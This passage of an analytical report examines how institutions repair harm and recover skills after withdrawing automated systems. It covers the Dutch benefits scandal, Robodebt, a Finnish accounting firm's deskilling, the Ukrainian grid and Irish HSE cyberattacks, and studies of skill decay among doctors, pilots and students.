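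Much of the harm came from what officials did next. They could reclaim a whole year's benefit because a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament, lists five signs that officials treated a parent with bias:

- they stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case;
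- they demanded too many documents;
- they ran a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- they noticed that information was missing but did not ask for it;
- they refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of the five mentions the risk score. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but investigations were ruinous because of the rules and the officials' habits, which switching off the model did not change.

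Robodebt left much less to officials. Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show income for the whole year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains how the scheme compared the two:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

If the average fortnightly income differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt. The method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose a student receives benefits for six months, correctly reporting no income, and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. The annual income is A$26,000, so the formula assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. The student appears to have hidden A$13,000 and has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

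According to BTW Media, the scheme began with manual checks in 2015, moved online in 2016 and later involved more staff again. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that by late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Officials had previously made about that many checks in a year. About 526,000 people eventually received a notice.

### Reopening the Dutch files

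A Dutch parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Many of these families had gone into debt or bankruptcy. According to Amnesty's figures, cited by Frimpong, youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

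The finance ministry gave a new organisation, UHT, the job of rechecking the files. Parents had to apply, and more than 69,000 did. UHT first made a quick check and paid €30,000 to those who passed it. A full assessment followed, in which the parent's own account counted most. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament, gives UHT's staff as 420 full-time equivalents in January 2021 and 2,320 in January 2025. By January 2026 the staff had fallen to 1,562.

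By the end of 2025, about five years after the inquiry, UHT had finished almost all the full assessments and recognised 43,753 victims, far more than the inquiry had counted. About a third of these victims had failed the quick check. The average payment was €40,400, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

Human review was slow even with so many staff. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still undecided. The law allows 12 weeks to decide an objection that goes to an advisory committee, which can be extended once by six weeks, but the committee's part alone took 21 weeks on average. Courts had ordered UHT 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the deadline 14,083 times. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that fines for lateness no longer worked as an incentive.

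The reviewers may also have been too generous. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for the recovery, called the report incorrect and incomplete. Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit because they had supposedly not answered a letter. The surviving records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied. Palmen says only a complete reassessment could settle who was wronged, and she refuses to put parents through one, so the government has no practical way to produce a better figure than NRC's, which may be wrong.

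The basic payment often does not cover the loss of a house, a business or years of income. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had claimed further damages, and the ministry expected about 26,000 claims in all. A committee was assessing the claims one by one and at that pace would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government began moving parents to two faster routes that rely mainly on standard amounts. Parents can tell their story to a foundation, SGH, or enter their losses on a ministry website, MijnHerstel.

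Four in five parents choose the foundation, SGH, although it takes about three times as long to make an offer, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month. It needed to complete at least 675 a month to keep the government on track to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Palmen told parliament again in October that this target was under pressure, according to 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

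The work may grow further. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to one victim's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti raised the ruling in parliament the following week (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The government had also promised to re-examine the files of all the children taken into care, but EenVandaag reported in September that this was not happening for the time being (*Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026).

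The recovery had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total. Only about €1.7 billion of the money spent was basic compensation. The rest went on things like paying off parents' debts, helping their children and running the operation.

### Cancelling the Australian debts

Australia could correct its error much faster. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government announced in November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Officials had to identify those debts but did not have to work out what each person had actually earned. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, and the government gave up its claim to that money.

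The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the inquiry's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry made 57 recommendations, including one for a body to monitor automated decisions across government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

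Compensation for distress and other harm took much longer than cancelling the debts. Victims reopened the class action after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million. A court approved the settlement in June 2026, bringing the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Much of that total is debts the government refunded or stopped collecting.

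Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect the new payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). About 125,000 people will owe no tax on the payments and will not lose benefits because of them, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In August, Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that financed the lawsuit was challenging the payout.

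By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had spent about €158,000 for each recognised victim. Australia's total comes to roughly A$4,600 for each person who received a notice. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the Dutch total includes help for relatives and the cost of reviewing unsuccessful applications, and Dutch families had often lost far more. But the kind of error also affected the cost. Robodebt made the same mistake in every file, so one decision could reverse it. Dutch officials had made thousands of separate judgements and kept poor records of them, so UHT had to reopen each case.

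An AI system that judged every case individually would probably leave a government with the same problem the Netherlands had. Better records would help, and Frimpong's proposed checklist for withdrawals includes preserving a system's decisions. But a reviewer could not determine the right decision from records alone, and a government that had delegated for decades would have far more files to reopen.

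### What remains after a system is withdrawn

Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what remains in an institution after it withdraws an AI system, and distinguishes six kinds, with a test for each. The paper applies the idea to the Dutch scandal but not to Robodebt, which was not AI, though the same tests work for both.

| What may remain | Frimpong's test, shortened | Netherlands | Australia |
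|---|---|---|---|
| Altered procedures | Does the workflow still assume the system's output? | Only inferred | Only inferred |
| Contaminated records | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | Only inferred for the risk scores | Documented until the government cancelled the debts |
| Lost skill | Could staff do the earlier task competently today? | Only inferred | Only inferred |
| Unresolved responsibility | Can the institution name who must repair the damage? | Partly documented | Partly documented |
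| Damaged legitimacy | Do people remain sceptical even if the system never affected them? | Political consequences documented | Political consequences documented |
| Unremedied harm | Do identifiable people still bear the harm? | Documented | Documented |

The evidence is strongest for unremedied harm, since thousands of Dutch parents are still waiting for an offer. The evidence on responsibility is more mixed. Frimpong points out that by 2021 the Dutch government had paid fewer than half of the recognised victims. Redress was slow, but the Netherlands does fairly well by the paper's own test, because a named minister and a dedicated organisation are in charge of the repair. As for blame for the original decisions, Australia's Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct over Robodebt.

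Frimpong's main evidence about legitimacy is the Dutch cabinet's resignation. That was a serious political consequence, but it does not show how far public trust fell or whether it recovered. The pandemic began soon after both systems ended, so their effect on trust would be hard to isolate even with a good series of national polls.

The Dutch government surveys parents in the recovery process. They gave the full assessment an average of 7.1 out of 10. Those who lodged an objection were less satisfied, and 41% of them gave the procedure a failing mark. Only 47% thought the final decision did justice to their situation. These surveys measure satisfaction with a service, and only among people who used it. The preference for SGH over the ministry's faster website may be a better sign of distrust, although some parents may expect a higher offer from someone who has listened to them.

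Frimpong uses a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 as an example of altered procedures and lost skill. The tool rated job applicants from one to five stars and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" because it had been trained on a decade of mostly male hires. Amazon abandoned it, but no independent account describes how its recruiters worked afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect on them is an inference.

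The welfare cases do not fill this gap. Dutch officials had never stopped making the decisions, so they had little chance to lose the skill. Australia brought more staff back into the process while Robodebt was still running. This suggests it could still find people to do the work, but does not show how well they did it. Better evidence on lost skill comes from a Finnish accounting firm that had to work without its software.

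The Dutch tax authority had people who could recognise the injustice. One of them, Palmen, a lawyer there, advised her superiors in 2017 to compensate a group of parents whom the authority had wronged, but they did not act on her advice.

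## An accounting firm, a power grid and a health service without their software

The Finnish firm's software had the narrow job of handling depreciation, the way companies write off the cost of machinery, vehicles and buildings over several years. In Finland, the amount a company writes off in its own books can differ from the amount it claims for tax, and the company has to track the difference. If it doesn't, the two sets of figures diverge, and after a few years the cause is hard to trace. Official guidance gives little practical help, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

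*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when the firm, given the pseudonym AccComp, gave up its specialised program in 2015. AccComp had almost 1,000 employees and kept other companies' accounts as well as its own. Its managers wanted one accounting system for everything, but the one they chose did not handle depreciation automatically, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

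*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) covers the same firm, with interviews up to 2020. It gives the program a new pseudonym but still calls the firm AccComp, and both papers begin with the same 13 interviews. AccComp used the program for over a decade according to the earlier paper, but for seven years according to the later one. Seven is more likely, because the later paper dates the program's arrival to 2008 and describes how the accountants managed before it.

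### Hidden deskilling at AccComp

The accountants entered an asset's cost and how to depreciate it, and the program calculated both sets of figures and filled in copies of the tax forms. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, which one accountant pasted into her replies. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed. The accountants could also view explanations of the calculations, but they rarely did because the results were always right.

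AccComp tried to keep some knowledge in the firm by making one accountant the program's "key user", who attended outside training and then taught the others. One colleague recalled not paying attention during these sessions because the software already handled whatever had changed, even though the accountants remained legally responsible for the reports.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the result latent deskilling, meaning that people lost a skill they once had and nobody could see the loss while the program worked. One accountant had done the calculations by hand before 2008 but had forgotten how. Another had never done them without the program, so she had no skill to lose. After several decades of delegation, most of the staff would be in her position.

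The loss began to show when AccComp prepared the new system and the accountants said which features they wanted. Managers ignored some of the requests, and the accountants could not list everything the old program had done for them. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one said. The firm left out a function it took for a "luxury feature", which allocated the differences between book and tax depreciation to the assets. The accountants were required to carry out this step.

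Nobody did the allocations by hand either, and eventually the balance sheets stopped matching. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the firm had missed two years of allocations, but they also quoted an accountant who said it noticed after one year. According to the 2023 paper, clients and the tax agency asked about mismatches some months after the switch. Clients may have noticed a problem well before the accountants found the cause. One client asked, "How can we trust your figures now?"

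To relearn the work, the accountants opened old client files in the discontinued program, compared its results with their own, and copied its tax form into Excel to work out its logic. They also studied the law, solved example cases together and wrote manuals. Managers sent them on chamber of commerce courses and this time made attendance compulsory. For the hardest problems, AccComp hired the program's former vendor, whose consultants traced the missing allocations and corrected the tax reports. The key user could not help because they had left soon after the decision to drop the program.

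By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Their manager hated the decision to drop the program but was glad that his staff understood the work again. He also thought the firm's profit margins were too thin to keep doing so much of it by hand, and AccComp began to automate the repetitive parts in the new system. The firm regained the ability to check and correct the work, and a government that took work back from AI could probably expect no more than that.

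The evidence comes from very few people. Only three of those interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems, and the 2023 paper reports four who had lost skills themselves. Nobody tested their skills before, during or after the years with the program, so the evidence depends on the memories of people who resented losing a tool they liked. Poor planning also explains part of the failure, since a complete list of the old program's functions would have exposed the missing allocations regardless of what the accountants remembered. Still, their accounts agree with each other, and clients complained about the errors.

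### How the loss feeds itself

AccComp's managers were as surprised as its accountants. To explain how a competent firm could miss this for seven years, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues diagrammed causes that feed back on each other. They adapted the diagram from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge called "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix weakens the lasting solution, as when a tired person drinks coffee instead of sleeping more.

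At AccComp the software was the quick fix, and the lasting solution was attentive accountants who knew the steps of the task, kept up with the law and checked the results.

| Loop | How it runs |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness | heavier task → more attention → more skill → lighter task |
| Reliance | heavier task → more reliance on software → lighter task |
| Individual skill erosion | more reliance → more complacency → less attention → less skill → heavier task → more reliance |
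| Organisational skill erosion | more reliance → better results → complacent managers → less enforcement of training → less attention → less skill → heavier task → more reliance |

The mindfulness and reliance loops are balancing, because each eases the burden that started it. The two erosion loops are reinforcing, because an increase in reliance leads to a further increase. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of links in which a rise in one thing lowers the next, and reinforcing if it has an even number. The individual skill erosion loop has two such links, because complacency lowers attention and skill lowers the burden of the task.

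"Heavier task" could mean the work done with the program or the work done without it. The work felt light while the program ran, and only doing it without the program became harder. An accountant would not notice that difficulty day to day, so it could hardly have led her to rely on the program more. It matters when somebody considers taking the work back but keeps the software because the work has become much harder. Managers at AccComp broke the loop by accident, because they did not know how hard the work had become.

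The diagram has no numbers, so it cannot show how fast skill declines or whether there is a point beyond which people cannot recover it. Professional accountants who reviewed the diagram found it understandable and useful, but their review did not test its predictions. The diagram does identify training as something managers can enforce even when results are good, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues expect outside pressure to make them do so in professions such as medicine.

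### Ukraine's power grid in December 2015

AccComp chose when to give up its software, but three regional electricity companies in Ukraine were forced to on 23 December 2015, when attackers broke into their control systems and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers struck all three companies within 30 minutes. They also wiped computers and flooded call centres with fake calls so that customers could not report the outage. Early reports counted only 80,000 customers because they covered just one company. Experts widely describe the outage as the first known to have been caused by a cyberattack, and Ukraine's security service blamed Russia.

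Power came back within one to six hours. According to LMU's *Ukraine Power Grid* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, staff travelled to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Breakers are large switches that connect or cut off parts of the grid, and those in Ukraine still had manual controls. Staff could therefore restore power even though the attackers had spent about six months studying the companies' computer networks.

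The companies took much longer to return to normal. Claims Journal (2016) reported that the affected sites were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later, and according to the LMU notes, the computer systems took months to recover fully. Insurance Journal (2016) describes the move to "manual operations" as essentially disconnecting the infected computers from the grid, so crews may not have been working every switch by hand all that time. The companies could evidently supply power for weeks without their full control systems, though they were less able to monitor and adjust the grid.

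The attack tested only a small part of Ukraine's grid. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, through which North American power companies share security information, rates the effect on the country's power system as low because the outage was short and affected few consumers. The rest of the grid was still working, so the crews only had to reconnect their customers to it. Restarting a whole country's network by hand would be far harder.

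### Irish hospitals on paper

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, with more than 130,000 staff, 54 acute hospitals and over 1,000 computer applications. Early on 14 May 2021, criminals who had been inside its network for eight weeks encrypted its files and demanded almost $20 million to unlock them. The HSE refused to pay. It shut down all its computer systems, including those the attackers had not reached, to stop the damage from spreading.

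Doctors and nurses lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and many of their phones at once. *Financial impact of cyber security attack*, a 2022 report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, records that radiotherapy stopped at five centres and the HSE arranged private hospital treatment for urgent patients. Staff could still take X-rays but could not see a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital. More than half of the acute hospitals cancelled some services.

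The official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), describes how staff kept the rest going. They wrote notes by hand, tracked beds on whiteboards and sent samples and test results by runner. Community services that still used paper charts adapted quickly. Elsewhere, some staff had never worked with paper records and risked missing information because it was not where they expected. One surgeon asked where to find a patient who had already had the operation.

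The HSE had long experience of emergencies, but it had planned for events such as storms, epidemics and terrorist attacks, and had assumed that its computers would keep working. Some hospitals had rehearsed using paper, but mostly for short failures of a single system. Staff often could not get at the existing recovery plans because nobody had printed them. The HSE also had no list of which systems to restore first, so its technicians had to compile one during the crisis.

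On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a free tool for unlocking the files, and the HSE's security contractors confirmed that it worked. Even so, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications by 14 June. It had recovered all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications by 21 September, 130 days after the attack. Hospitals came back online at different times over the summer, so some probably had to work on paper for weeks and others for months.

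PwC concluded that recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key, which the attackers had supplied. Without it, the HSE would probably have lost a great deal of data, because it had designed its backups to restore single systems and copied them to offline tape only periodically. The staff could keep treating patients, but they could not have recreated years of medical histories.

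Staff had to type months of handwritten notes into the restored systems, and some of the notes were incomplete or duplicated. The HSE told the Comptroller and Auditor General that it could not retrieve some data and that the loss would affect clinical practice for some time. The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, not counting the hours staff spent keeping paper records and entering them into the systems. Nobody has established how much patients suffered, partly because the pandemic was also causing cancellations.

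### What each organisation could fall back on

A manual fallback is the ability to keep a service running by hand when its automated system stops. The three organisations each had different parts of this ability.

| | AccComp | Ukrainian power companies | Irish health service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who knew the work | Few, and the best trained left | Crews who could operate substations | Yes for treatment, but some had never used paper records |
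| Equipment that worked by hand | Spreadsheets | Breakers with manual controls | Enough for much routine care, but not for radiotherapy |
| Records readable without the system | Old client files, still open to view | Not a reported obstacle to restoring power | Paper charts in some services |
| Outside help | Former vendor and training courses | Foreign investigators, after power was back | Army, security firms and private hospitals |
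| Time to recover | Skills improving after about two years | Hours for power, months for computers | More than four months |

Skill explains much of the difference in recovery speed. The Ukrainian crews and the Irish nurses had been doing their jobs the day before the attacks, with software that supported their work but did not replace it. They lost tools and information but still knew what to do. AccComp's accountants had not practised their task for seven years, and they took far longer to recover, although the task was much smaller than running a hospital. Recovery from a cyberattack is therefore poor evidence that officials could resume work that AI had done for decades.

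Experience with the older method also matters. When the computer system for blood tests failed at a large English hospital in 2016, junior doctors seemed to struggle without routine results, while most senior doctors were untroubled. A workforce can lose this experience through retirement alone.

Outside help was useful to the extent that the helpers knew the work. AccComp's former vendor understood its problem exactly, but the firm had to buy back knowledge from the company it had stopped using. The Irish army and security contractors brought order and technical skill, yet HSE staff spent significant time in the first days explaining to outside firms how the health service worked. A government that took work back from an AI company might need that company's help for years and would be in a weak position to bargain over the price.

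Ireland also had a fallback partly because its health service had been slow to modernise. PwC found that the services still using paper were arguably the best equipped to keep treating patients, and it took this as a sign of how much modernising remained. Digital records help doctors on ordinary days, but each service that gives up paper makes the next long outage harder to manage unless it deliberately keeps another way of working.

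The failures also differed in how quickly people noticed them. Everyone in a blacked-out town knew the power was off, and Irish doctors knew within hours that their records were gone, but AccComp's accountants went on producing tax reports that looked normal. Much of a government's work is more like the accountants'. If pensions stop, people complain within days, but if officials forget to update a land register or check a category of tax returns, the error may go unnoticed for years.

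## How fast people and organisations lose skills and regain them

AccComp's accountants lost the ability to calculate depreciation sometime in their seven years with the software, but nobody tested them along the way, so we don't know how fast they lost it. A government that wanted to take work back from AI would need to know how fast skills fade. If they faded within weeks, it would have to keep officials in constant practice, whereas if they lasted for decades, it could call people out of retirement. Researchers have measured how fast doctors, pilots and laboratory volunteers lose skills. Economists have tried to do the same for shipyards and aircraft factories, which can lose know-how when people leave, even if nobody forgets anything.

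### Doctors who search for polyps with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The clinics then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place.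 The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics filled the free appointments from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. The new patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which has the opposite effect. Adjusting for age and sex left the estimate almost unchanged, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that the two groups differed in other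 ways. Zhou also notes that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent looking. They may have hurried because they had nearly twice as many patients.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a higher rate than without AI in the same months but lower than before AI arrived. We would expect this if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it.

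Even if AI caused the whole decline, three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less attentive when no software was helping them, and people can probably regain attention faster than knowledge. In a letter with the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) raise a similar possibility, which they call skill reallocation: doctors may leave the spotting to the software and concentrate on other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Three of the original researchers replied that their study was hypothesis-generating.

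*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline over a much longer period at a Japanese hospital. The study followed doctors from 2021 to 2023, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI held steady, and the doctors who were best at the start improved. But three years is long enough for doctors to get better for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

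The matching was not perfect either. In their letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suspect that the software draws attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team thinks it more likely that the patients differed, because the cancers averaged two centimetres across and would have been hard to miss. If so, the comparison of detection rates is also less reliable.

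The closest test of what happens after AI is taken away is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

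| Examinations with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced group's apparent gain largely disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, because the three doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start did few examinations in the last phase.

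However, the trial cannot rule out a modest loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if doctors lose skill while using AI regularly and regain it after they stop. Nobody measured how the Norwegian doctors performed unaided during the AI phase, so this remains a guess.

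*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That is very little evidence for such a widely discussed danger, and it concerns doctors who still did the whole job while a machine flagged things for them, which is very different from handing the job over.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have handed over more of their work to automation, and for longer. An autopilot moves the controls, and a flight management computer works out the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg automatically. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took these systems away one at a time.

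Casner and colleagues call the pilots rusty, but the pilots retained their manual flying skills well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off, yet most of the 16 held their course, height and speed tolerably that way.

The pilots did much worse when navigating without the computer. They could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged where they had to abandon the landing if they could not see the runway, and six then flew the wrong heading. One pilot made no such error in the exercise. All 16 had learned this kind of navigation thoroughly in training, but none still practised it.

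The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. All 16 pilots said something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 still followed it away from their assigned height. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. The pilots noticed faults easily but found it hard to work out which instrument to believe and to act on it in time.

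Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills resemble tying shoes or riding a bike, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. Governing relies almost entirely on cognitive skills. Finding out why two sets of accounts disagree, as a budget official may have to do, is closer to diagnosing a faulty altimeter than to handling a plane's controls.

Watching the computer attentively may help to preserve these skills. The more often pilots' minds wandered, the more navigation errors they made, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. This is only suggestive, because the study had 16 pilots and inattentive people may be worse navigators whether or not they use a computer. A more basic gap is that nobody tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. Their training makes it likely that they once navigated better, but the size of the loss is unknown.

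### Measured rates of decay

Laboratory studies do have a before and an after. Researchers train volunteers, test them, send them away and test them again. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 53 articles of this kind in what became the standard reference. They expressed each loss in a common unit:

d = (average score after the break − average score straight after training) ÷ standard deviation

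The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If d is −1, the average person after the break does about as well as someone at the 16th percentile of the freshly trained group.

| Time without practice | Results combined | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
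| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues' abstract gives a slightly larger loss, −1.4, for breaks of more than a year. They conclude that skill loss grows with time, but the figures don't rise steadily. People seem to have lost less after two months than after two days, probably because each row combines different tasks. Half of all the results come from the first week, and only three cover breaks of more than a year, which is very little evidence for any claim about breaks that long. The kind of task made a clearer difference. People lost an average of 1.15 on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks, which fits what happened to the pilots. Accuracy also fell about three times as much as speed, so people who return to old work may work quickly but make mistakes.

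*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports, covering only skills that involve movement, from typing to surgery. It estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. An earlier version of the analysis, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), estimates that the gains disappear entirely after one to two and a half years.

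These rates mostly describe people who had recently learned a skill, so they probably overstate how fast experienced officials would lose theirs. Arthur and colleagues took 88% of their results from laboratories, where volunteers may train for an afternoon on a task that means nothing to them. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis limited to the kind of training employers use, found a much smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear straight-line relationship with time. People who keep practising well after they become competent also tend to forget more slowly, and someone who has assessed taxes for twenty years has had a great deal of such practice.

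Some knowledge lasts for decades. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested more than 700 people who had studied Spanish at school or university up to 50 years earlier. They had lost much of their Spanish within about six years, but what remained stayed nearly constant for another 25 years. How much they kept depended mainly on how well they had originally learned it.

### Relearning

Someone who fails a test after a long break has not necessarily gone back to being a beginner. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who founded the experimental study of memory in the 1880s, measured this by learning lists of meaningless syllables and then learning them again later:

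savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) ÷ time to learn

Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and timed himself relearning them. After a day he saved about a third of the original time, and after a month still about a fifth, although by then he could recite very little. Skills with more structure last longer. In 1962 Edwin Fleishman and James Parker reported on volunteers who had trained for weeks to control a simulated aircraft and then stopped for up to two years. The volunteers had lost little skill, and they regained it within minutes of starting again.

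Decay rates are hard to interpret because volunteers relearn during the test. A long test therefore makes the loss look smaller than a short one does, and Tatel warns researchers to separate skill loss from relearning. A government taking work back from AI would probably find it more useful to know how long officials need to become competent again than how well they perform on the first day.

Relearning is not always quick, though. Tatel cites research on tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore skills such as operating a missile launcher. AccComp's accountants were still improving after two years, but they also had to learn tax rules that had changed while the program did the work, whereas Fleishman and Parker's volunteers returned to exactly the same machine.

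### People who never learned the skill

Only people who once learned a skill can relearn it. Officials who joined after AI took over the work would be learning it for the first time, so research on students and beginners is a better guide for them than research on forgetting.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practise mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. The students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower in the exam that followed, when nobody could use AI. The students with the hint-giving version did far better in practice than those without AI and about as well in the exam, so the harm seems to come from getting the answer without working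 for it.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in 2026. They asked 52 people, most of them early in their careers, to write code with a software library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant. The assisted group finished only slightly faster and then averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. The largest gap was in questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's code. Within the assisted group, those who asked the AI to explain things scored much better than those who had it write everything, although these subgroups were small and people had chosen for themselves how to work.

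Both experiments measured learning over a few hours of practice, and people who learn less at first may catch up within a year. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), however, compared the later work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. People may learn to spot growths well when a machine points out examples, whereas a student who copies a solution sees only the final step of the reasoning.

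Good results can hide missing skills for years. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 American colonoscopies in which AI raised detection among doctors at every level of experience. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to depend on the AI, and that it could hide what they cannot do until someone removes it. An agency that judges its recruits by the work they produce with AI would run the same risk.

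### How much shipyards and aircraft factories forget

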